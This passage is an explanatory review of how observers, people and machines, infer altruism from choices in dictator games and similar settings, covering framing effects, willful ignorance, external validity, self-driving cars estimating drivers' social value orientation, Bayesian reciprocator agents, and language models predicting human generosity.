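Theories based only on payoffs can't explain the first fall, from 71% to 35%. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a chooser in this game gives only if their guilt parameter is above 0.5, and such a person would rather give nothing than take. Adding the option to take a dollar should therefore not change their choice.

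Random choice doesn't explain it either. Under the softmax rule, adding an option doesn't change the ratio between any one chooser's probabilities of picking the existing options. In the ordinary version, about 2.4 people gave something for each person who gave nothing. When choosers could take a dollar, about 20% did, and among the rest the ratio fell to about 0.8. If anything, the ratio should have risen, because those who take the dollar should mostly be people who would otherwise have given nothing.

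If the groups were comparable, at least six in seven of the people who gave in the ordinary version would not have given when they could take up to 5 dollars. The groups were small, so this figure is rough, but an observer who saw someone give in the ordinary version would usually have been wrong to expect the same person to give in the version that allowed taking up to 5 dollars.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, found a similar reversal in an experiment that predated List's, and considered two explanations. One is that people guess what the experiment is about and act accordingly, which would make their generosity an artefact of the laboratory. The other is that the value of an option really depends on what else is available. Bardsley thinks the data favour the first.

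List puts more weight on social norms. When an experimenter hands someone money and asks whether they want to share it, giving nothing is the most selfish thing they can do. If they can also take the recipient's money, leaving it alone shows some restraint. The version with earned money fits this account. The payoffs and options were the same as in the previous version, but the median chooser took nothing, compared with $4.50 before, and 66% neither gave nor took. Pure selfishness can't explain why so many people left the money alone, and altruism can't explain the rest of the results.

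### Choosing not to know

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang used a binary dictator game to test whether people avoid learning how their choices affect others. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid $5. For some choosers, A gave the recipient $1 and B gave $5. When choosers knew this, 74% chose B.

Other choosers saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be as above or swapped, and that if they were swapped, A was better for both people. They could click a button to find out for free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the research that followed, reports that 44% chose without looking. Among choosers whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 37% took B.

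No altruism weight can explain this. Someone who looks can take (5, 5) if there is a conflict and (6, 5) if there isn't. Someone who doesn't look and takes A gets (6, 1) or (6, 5). For a chooser with altruism weight a, looking is better if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 5a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 5a) > \tfrac{1}{2}(6 + a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 5a)$$

which simplifies to a > 1/4. That is also the condition for preferring (5, 5) to (6, 1), so everyone who would take B when informed should look. The same is true of people who dislike being ahead, with a guilt parameter of 0.2 as the threshold in both cases.

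At least 74% should therefore have looked, but only 56% did. If the groups were similar, about four in ten of those who didn't look would have given up the dollar if they had known what that would do. An observer would call these people generous in one version and selfish in the other.

People may also not click because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because doing nothing feels less blameworthy than doing harm. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed most of these differences between clicking and not clicking by making every chooser open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. They also made sure that nobody, including themselves, could link a choice to a person. About 53% still chose not to know, and the share who took the fair option fell from 78% with full information to 22%. With only 27 choosers, the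 size of the fall is uncertain.

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided the information and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. This effect is substantial, but less than half the size of the original effect. Vu and colleagues think the evidence fits people looking for an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

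But some people who don't look aren't making an excuse. Grossman and Hua say that inattention or short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizeable share of these choices. In one experiment, far fewer choosers stayed ignorant when they had to decide actively whether to look, and fewer still when they were shown the information unless they declined it. Across 14 studies, the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. A few people avoid the information so that they won't be tempted out of a generous choice. An observer who sees someone decline to look therefore has a second ambiguous choice to interpret.

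### Exits and wording

Some choosers will pay a dollar to avoid the game, according to Capraro and colleagues. In a 10-dollar game, someone who pays to leave gets 9 dollars and the recipient gets nothing, although the chooser could have stayed and kept all 10, or kept 9 and given 1. A selfish person would rather keep all 10, and an altruist or someone who wants equality would rather give 1 than leave. These people most likely leave because they would feel obliged to give if they stayed.

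Wording can change people's choices even when the options stay the same. Capraro and colleagues describe a game in which one person chooses between an equal split among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. People choose the equal split more often if the experimenter labels it "more fair", and the larger total more often if that is labelled "more generous". An observer who didn't see the labels might conclude that the first group disliked inequality and the second cared about the total. Morally loaded words also affect giving in dictator games, apparently by changing what choosers think is right.

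It is less clear whether people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same splits as taking from the recipient instead of giving. (List's experiment, by contrast, added new payoffs.) Some experiments found that people left the recipient more under the "taking" description, but several others found no difference. Observers in studies by Raihani and Bell and by Blain and colleagues judged taking more harshly than giving. If choosers behave much the same under both descriptions, these observers may have read too much into the wording.

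### How a norm can pass for altruism

A simple way to include these influences is to add a term to the altruist's utility function:

$$U = x + a\,y + n\,N$$

N is how appropriate an option seems, given the other options and the wording, and n is how much the chooser cares about appropriateness. The same term could also stand for the wish to look good to an audience or to oneself.

When choosers can only give, an option usually seems more appropriate the more the recipient gets. If N is simply k times y, the formula becomes

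$$U = x + (a + nk)\,y$$

so choices reveal only the sum in the bracket. A chooser with an altruism weight of 0.5 and no concern for norms behaves exactly like one with an altruism weight of 0.1 and an nk of 0.4. An observer whose model has no norm term will give both of them a weight of 0.5.

The mistake shows only when the situation changes. Suppose each chooser can give up 1 dollar to give the recipient 4, and nobody would think badly of them for refusing, so k is zero. The first chooser still gives up the dollar, because 0.5 × 4 = 2 is more than 1, but the second doesn't, because 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 is less than 1.

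It is harder to say which of these influences matters most. Larson and Capra's informed choosers were mostly fair even though nobody could identify them, so fear of the experimenter's disapproval can't fully explain their fairness. But people still know what they chose, and they may follow a norm even when they are alone.

### Do choices in the game predict behaviour elsewhere?

Winking and Mizer went beyond anonymity by not telling people they were in an experiment. As Decision Science News reports, they gave people a windfall and a chance to share it with a stranger. According to *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a blog post about the study, none of 60 people gave the stranger anything. That result is compatible with a true giving rate of up to about 6%, while about 64% of people usually give something in the laboratory.

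People can be much more generous outside the laboratory when someone asks them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested whether the people who give in games are also the ones who help elsewhere. Their working paper, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), describes the procedure. In London, 363 people signed up for three sessions in one week. They played seven games in the second, including the dictator game, and left the third with 30 pounds in cash. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five things:

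| Request | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Help to carry two boxes | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a short call | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 58% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 50% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 33% |

In the working paper, one of 48 correlations between a game decision and a response to these requests was statistically significant. In the published version, one of 40 was significant, and none survived a correction for the number of tests, according to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*. Chance alone would produce about two significant correlations in 40.

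This is good evidence that the games don't predict such behaviour strongly. It can't rule out a weak link, because each person faced only one request and the groups had between 44 and 73 people, too few to reliably detect correlations below about 0.3 to 0.4. Carelessness in the games is an unlikely explanation, since most of the correlations between game decisions were significant.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between choices in games and behaviour in the field, which means that game choices account for about 2% of the differences between people's behaviour in the field. The true correlation may be even lower if researchers were less likely to publish null results.

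Researchers also have not agreed on what the games should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, found that 78% of the dictator-game papers they reviewed in leading economics journals linked the game to real settings, such as charity, taxation and bargaining between couples. Researchers can easily find an analogy to explain a correlation between the game and behaviour outside it, or explain the lack of one by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour.

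### Evidence that the games can do better

One act is a poor measure of how helpful someone is, since even a generous person may refuse to lend a phone because they are late. Suppose a person's helpful acts on different days correlate at only 0.1, and the preference measured in a game has a true correlation of 0.5 with general helpfulness. The measured preference would then correlate at about 0.16 with a single act, which is close to the average correlation in the literature, but at about 0.39 with the average of 14 such acts.

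*Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports a study that tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Behavior in the games correlated weakly with single acts and substantially more strongly with many acts combined. Participants reported their acts by reconstructing their days, so anyone who liked to appear generous could have done so in both the games and the reports.

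In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (2023), the same researchers changed the dictator game step by step to make it more like the behaviour they wanted to predict, introducing a recipient in real need, money that the chooser had earned and a face-to-face request. A few days later, participants met someone collecting for charity. Game choices correlated much more strongly with donations as the game came to resemble that meeting. The correlation did not rise for a second behaviour, whether people followed an emailed link about volunteering. The changes therefore made the game better at predicting one kind of giving, but there is little sign that they revealed a more general motive.

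Some differences between people do last. Bas, Roberts and colleagues, in *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action*, asked participants to judge quickly whether people in photographs deserved help. Individual participants judged between 33% and 81% of them deserving. About 300 days later, participants who had been readier to see people as deserving gave more weight to others in a separate task about helping. Those who had distinguished more sharply between deserving and undeserving people also varied more in how they treated different recipients. The journal's editors wanted a larger sample. Both tasks also took place in a study, so the results are stronger evidence of stability over time than of prediction outside the laboratory. They also suggest that to infer a chooser's motives, an observer needs to know what the chooser thinks of the recipient.

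### What it costs to add context

Bayes' rule still applies in these cases, because the observer's model of choice can include norms, audiences and excuses as well as payoffs. Houlihan and colleagues, for example, modelled *Golden Balls* players as caring about their reputation. With such a model, an observer who sees someone take 6 dollars without looking can update on both the decision not to look and the decision to take the money.

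But each new term requires choices in which the influence it represents changes while the payoffs stay the same. *Wigglers and the Willing*, a preprint, describes a design that measures both how much each person uses moral excuses and how they trade off money against principles. It requires three versions of the game: one where the chooser weighs their own payoff against another person's, one where they weigh the payoffs of two other people, and one that gives them plausible deniability.

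The number of choices needed can grow quickly as more features of the game vary. Suppose a researcher varies whether the chooser can take, whether the wording is moral, whether the recipient's payoff is hidden and whether anyone is watching. These four features give 16 situations. Stanley and colleagues' simulated observers needed 25 games to estimate altruism well in one situation, so repeating this in all 16 would take 400 choices per person. Their human participants each gave only about 94 responses. Far fewer than 400 choices would be enough if the four influences simply add together, but the researcher would first have to check this.

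Researchers can work with fewer choices if they ask other people how appropriate each option seems. They can then take N from those ratings and estimate only n from the chooser's behaviour. This also guards against inventing a norm afterwards to explain whatever the chooser did.

In daily life, observers can't rerun someone's choice under different conditions. Someone who sees a colleague put 20 dollars into a collection while their manager watches can't tell from that what the colleague would have given in private.

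## Can machines infer how people weigh their own interests against others'?

A machine can infer social preferences by working back from choices through a utility function, as a human observer might. Stanley and colleagues' Utility Bayesian Model does this, although they built it to describe people. Engineers want such inferences so that a self-driving car can predict whether another driver will make room for it, or a program that divides resources on someone's behalf can estimate how much that person cares about others.

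### Drivers who make room

A driver who brakes to let another car merge gives up a little time and comfort to save the other driver more. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated drivers' social value orientation from decisions like this. They gave each driver the utility function

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

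where each r is a driver's reward and φ (phi) is the angle to be estimated. As on the social value orientation slider, 0° is selfish, 45° gives both rewards equal weight and negative angles are competitive. The welfare trade-off ratio is the tangent of the angle. If braking costs a driver 1 unit of reward and gains the other driver 2, the first driver will brake only if the ratio is above 0.5, which means an angle above about 27°.

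In a dictator game the payoffs are on the screen, but nobody can see a driver's rewards. Schwarting and colleagues therefore first used recordings of human driving to estimate how much drivers value things like comfort, progress and distance from other cars. Their program then estimates the angle in four steps:

1. It considers a range of possible angles for the driver.
2. For each angle, it calculates the path the car should take if every driver does the best they can, given what the others do.
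3. It compares these paths with the car's actual path and gives a higher likelihood to angles whose paths are closer.
4. It uses the most likely angle to predict the car's next movements, and updates the estimate as the car moves.

The researchers tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges into heavy traffic on an American highway. The table shows the squared error in the predicted positions, relative to the simplest model.

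| Assumption about drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| They treat other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| They respond to one another but are selfish | 0.947 |
| They have the single angle that best fits each merge | 0.821 |
| They have an angle that can change during the merge | 0.753 |

Schwarting and colleagues report a 25% improvement, but about 5 points of it come from modeling drivers as responding to one another. Estimating the angle reduced the error by about 20% compared with the selfish model. These are squared errors, so the typical distance between predicted and actual positions fell by less, roughly 13% from the simplest model to the best.

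Predictions are best when the angle is allowed to change over time, which is also a reason to doubt that it measures a lasting preference. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked selfish at first, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then selfish again once the other car was in. Anything missing from the estimated rewards, such as a moment's inattention, could also show up as a change in concern for others. Merging drivers looked more competitive than the drivers around them, but this may reflect their need to find a gap, since the same person presumably merges on some days and lets others in on other days.

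The researchers tested the method in a simulation where they set one car's angle to 80°, which is close to pure altruism. The program's estimate was poor while the cars barely affected each other, quickly settled on the right value during the merge, and drifted away afterwards. Driving on an empty road shows little about a driver's concern for others, just as a choice in a dictator game shows little when both options pay the recipient the same.

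### Programs that cooperate with their own kind

Schwarting and colleagues' program estimates how much a driver cares about others, but an engineer has to set how much the self-driving car itself cares. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, made the second weight depend on the first kind of inference. Their program, the Bayesian Reciprocator, has the utility function

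$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij}\,R_j$$

where R is a player's payoff and B_ij is the probability, according to player i, that player j has this same utility function. The altruism weight is therefore a belief, and it changes with the evidence.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to pay 1 point to give the other 3. Bob is a Reciprocator. He starts with a 50% belief (B) that Alice is one too, and 25% each that she is selfish or an altruist who counts both payoffs equally. A Reciprocator gives if 3B is more than 1, so Bob gives as long as his belief that Alice is a Reciprocator is above one third. If players do the opposite of what they intend 2% of the time, Bob's beliefs change as follows.

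| What Bob sees | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gives | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Alice keeps her point | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| Alice keeps her point after Bob kept his | 66% | 1% | 33% |

In the last two rows Alice makes the same choice, but Bob would give to her afterwards only in the final row. If Bob has just kept his own point, a Reciprocator in Alice's position would think he was selfish and refuse to help him. Bob can only see this if he works out what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by having each program calculate what an outsider would conclude from the events that both players saw.

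They then simulated populations of 10 players in which more successful types spread. The payoffs differed in every game, so no player could rely on a fixed rule such as copying the other's last move. With mistakes in 2.5% of actions, Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings, they still did better than selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. Reciprocators coped less well with misperception. When players met only once but everyone could watch, selfish players took over if observers misread 7.5% or more of the actions.

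The Reciprocator cares only about players of its own type, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator." If Bob, a Reciprocator, became certain that Alice was an unconditional altruist, he would stop helping her, even though she would still help him.

The simulations also made the inference easier than it would be with people. Each Reciprocator started with a full list of the types, like the Perfect Oracle in Stanley and colleagues' comparison, and few people would fit any of the three types exactly. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* describes another model closer to the human problem. It learns from a few people's decisions how they trade off their own welfare against that of relatives, friends and strangers, and applies this to people it has never observed.

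### What chatbots expected people to give in 2023

Researchers can ask a language model to predict people's choices without specifying a utility function. In an early test from 2023, reported in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) collected the instructions for 108 dictator games run in 12 countries. They gave each set to the chatbots GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat and asked how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. Bard and Bing Chat often misunderstood the question or repeated the same errors.

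In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% of the money on average, but they gave 30.6%. The researchers had the full range of gifts for 41 of these games.

| Gift | Share of people | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4's predicted distribution of giving had its three peaks in the right places, but the last one, at giving everything, was far too high. If GPT-4 had predicted that the 13% of people it wrongly placed there would give nothing, its average would have been about right. Its predictions were no better for papers already online before 2021, when its training data ended, so it was probably not just repeating results from that data.

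In six of the games, people could give either everything or nothing. These games differed only in the verb that described the choice. About 5% of people chose the altruistic option when the instructions used "boost", compared with 29% when they used "steal". GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most altruism, but it overestimated the rates, predicting 37% for "boost" and 55% for "steal". The researchers suggest that the overestimates came from the training text or from the later stage of training in which people rate the model's answers, but they could not test either explanation.

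### How well newer models predict people

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, the newest from July 2026, on records of people playing economic games online. In the dictator game, the chooser divided 100 dollars. The models made some predictions after seeing the person's earlier gifts, and others after seeing only what the person did in different games, such as investing money with a stranger. The table shows the average error in dollars for five of the models.

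| Model | After seeing earlier gifts | After seeing only other games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.4 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.7 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.0 | 19.4 |

The first column is weak evidence that the models infer motives, because many people may give the same amount each time. Huang and colleagues do not report how well a program would do by predicting that each person repeats their last gift. The second column is a better test, since the model has to apply what it learned from one kind of game to another.

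Another of their results provides a rough baseline for the second column. When the models saw only the rules and had to choose a first gift, all nine commercial models scored exactly 25.8 on a measure of distance from people's actual gifts, most likely because they all gave the same answer every time. If so, predicting that answer for everyone would produce an average error of 25.8 dollars, and seeing a person's choices in other games would have reduced the commercial models' errors by only about 1 to 6 dollars. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different samples of people, and a better-chosen fixed answer might have had a smaller error.

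These errors may partly reflect inconsistency in people's own choices. If someone's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to their behaviour in another, even an ideal observer would make large errors, and Huang and colleagues don't estimate how small the errors could be. Their instructions may also have made the models less accurate. They told the model that it was a player, listed the person's past choices as its own, and asked what it would choose next. They never asked it how much the person cared about anyone else.

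The models did much better when Huang and colleagues asked them to state the distribution of a whole population's choices instead of playing the games. The error is the average amount by which people's choices would have to move, on a 100-point scale, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Across nine roles in economic games, it fell from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 24.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A predicted average can't be off by more than this amount, so Gemini's averages were off by no more than about 5 points per role. GPT-4's average was off by 12 points in the 2023 test. That test covered only dictator games, but the improvement is probably real.

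These results suggest that the newest models tested predict fairly well how generous people are as a group, but are much worse at predicting how generous a particular person will be. Training on this kind of data may do little to close that gap. When Huang and colleagues trained two open models on records of other people's behaviour, predictions of whole populations improved by 46% to 63%, while predictions of individuals improved by 4% to 12%.

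Another approach uses a language model for one part of the inference and Bayes' rule for the rest. Outside the laboratory, observers have no list of the options a chooser turned down. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model to suggest likely alternatives, such as what else two people sharing one burrito at a food truck could have ordered. A structured model of choice can then evaluate these alternatives.

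### Inferring a language model's own weights

Researchers also use these methods to find out what weights language models' own choices imply. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to questions designed to elicit their preferences with their choices in games. In every model and every game, the model's choices earned it more than predicted from its answers. The altruism weights inferred from the games were close to zero.

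Some of the models' partners still did well. In one game, everyone loses if the group contributes too little, so even a selfish player has a reason to contribute. An observer who looked only at the partners' earnings could mistake self-interested contributions for generosity.

A researcher who watches a person choose has to estimate the utilities behind the choice and allow for randomness. A language model removes this source of uncertainty because it computes a score for every possible answer before producing one, and anyone with access to the model can read those scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses them in place of estimated utilities. But the models' preferences changed with how the researchers presented the options, and researchers can't tell from the scores which presentation, if any, reveals what a model "really" prefers.

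### One altruism weight and one bias

The same difficulty arises with people, and it affects every method described so far. Imagine a chooser who values a split at x + ay but tends to overlook what the recipient gets, and so acts as if the value were

$$x + q\,a\,y$$

where q is the share of the recipient's payoff that the chooser takes into account. Choices reveal only the product qa. If this is 0.2, the chooser will refuse to give up 1 point to give the recipient 4, because 0.2 × 4 is only 0.8. At least two kinds of people would behave this way.

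| Chooser | a | q | Value to them of the recipient's 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares little and overlooks nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cares more and overlooks a lot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |

These two people make each choice with the same probability in every dictator game. But the second would want to make the sacrifice if they thought about it properly. A machine that divided points on their behalf should therefore keep the point when acting for the first person and give it up when acting for the second.

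An experimenter might try to separate these explanations by displaying the recipient's payoff in large red numbers. If the chooser then acts as if the product were 0.5, the second explanation looks right. However, the display might instead have pressured someone whose true weight is 0.2 into counting the recipient's points two and a half times over (0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5). The choices show that q became 2.5 times as large, but not whether q was 1 before the display changed or afterwards.

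This question arises with real people because of the verbs used in the binary games. An observer who saw only the "steal" version would infer much more altruism than one who saw only the "boost" version. People may give more than they want to because they are ashamed to "steal", or they may easily forget that someone goes without when the word is "boost".

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they want.

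In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing, including absurd ones. The chooser in the example might value every split at −x − 0.2y and always take the option they like less. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible ones. An observer has to add assumptions that can't be inferred from the behaviour.

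### Ways to deal with unknown biases

One reply is to infer the bias and the preferences together. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation, using a model in which a reward t steps away is worth only 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a donut shop on the way there is worth 6. A walker starts five steps from the café and four from the donut shop. At that distance the café is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the donuts 6/5, or 1.2, so the walker sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth 6 and the café, one step further on, is worth only 5, so the walker goes in for donuts.

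The route reveals the temptation, because someone who had wanted donuts all along would have gone to another branch of the donut shop, closer to the start. Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by one walker, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café, while a model that allowed only for random mistakes inferred a preference for donuts. In a separate experiment, 120 people judged explanations for single trips like these and also rated temptation the most plausible. But they had already seen the walker show a preference for the café, which made temptation easier to recognise.

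Machines can tell a bias from a preference when the bias affects choices in a way that a preference would not. Temptation does this because it changes with distance, but always overlooking 60% of the recipient's payoff does not. Evans and colleagues also told their model which biases to look for. The 59% figure is not much better than even odds.

Another reply is that many machines don't need to separate q from a. A self-driving car has to predict whether the other driver will brake, and the product of q and a is enough for that, at least until something changes how attentive the driver is. The distinction matters more for a program that advises people or decides for them.

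Engineers can also add assumptions that most people would accept, such as that people rarely choose what they like least, or that a choice someone later regrets was more likely to be a mistake. The first assumption rules out a chooser who consistently acts against their own preferences. To decide between weights of 0.2 and 0.5, engineers would need a more debatable assumption, such as that people show their true preferences when both payoffs are easy to see. They could also ask people which decision they would stand by, though some would probably overstate their generosity.
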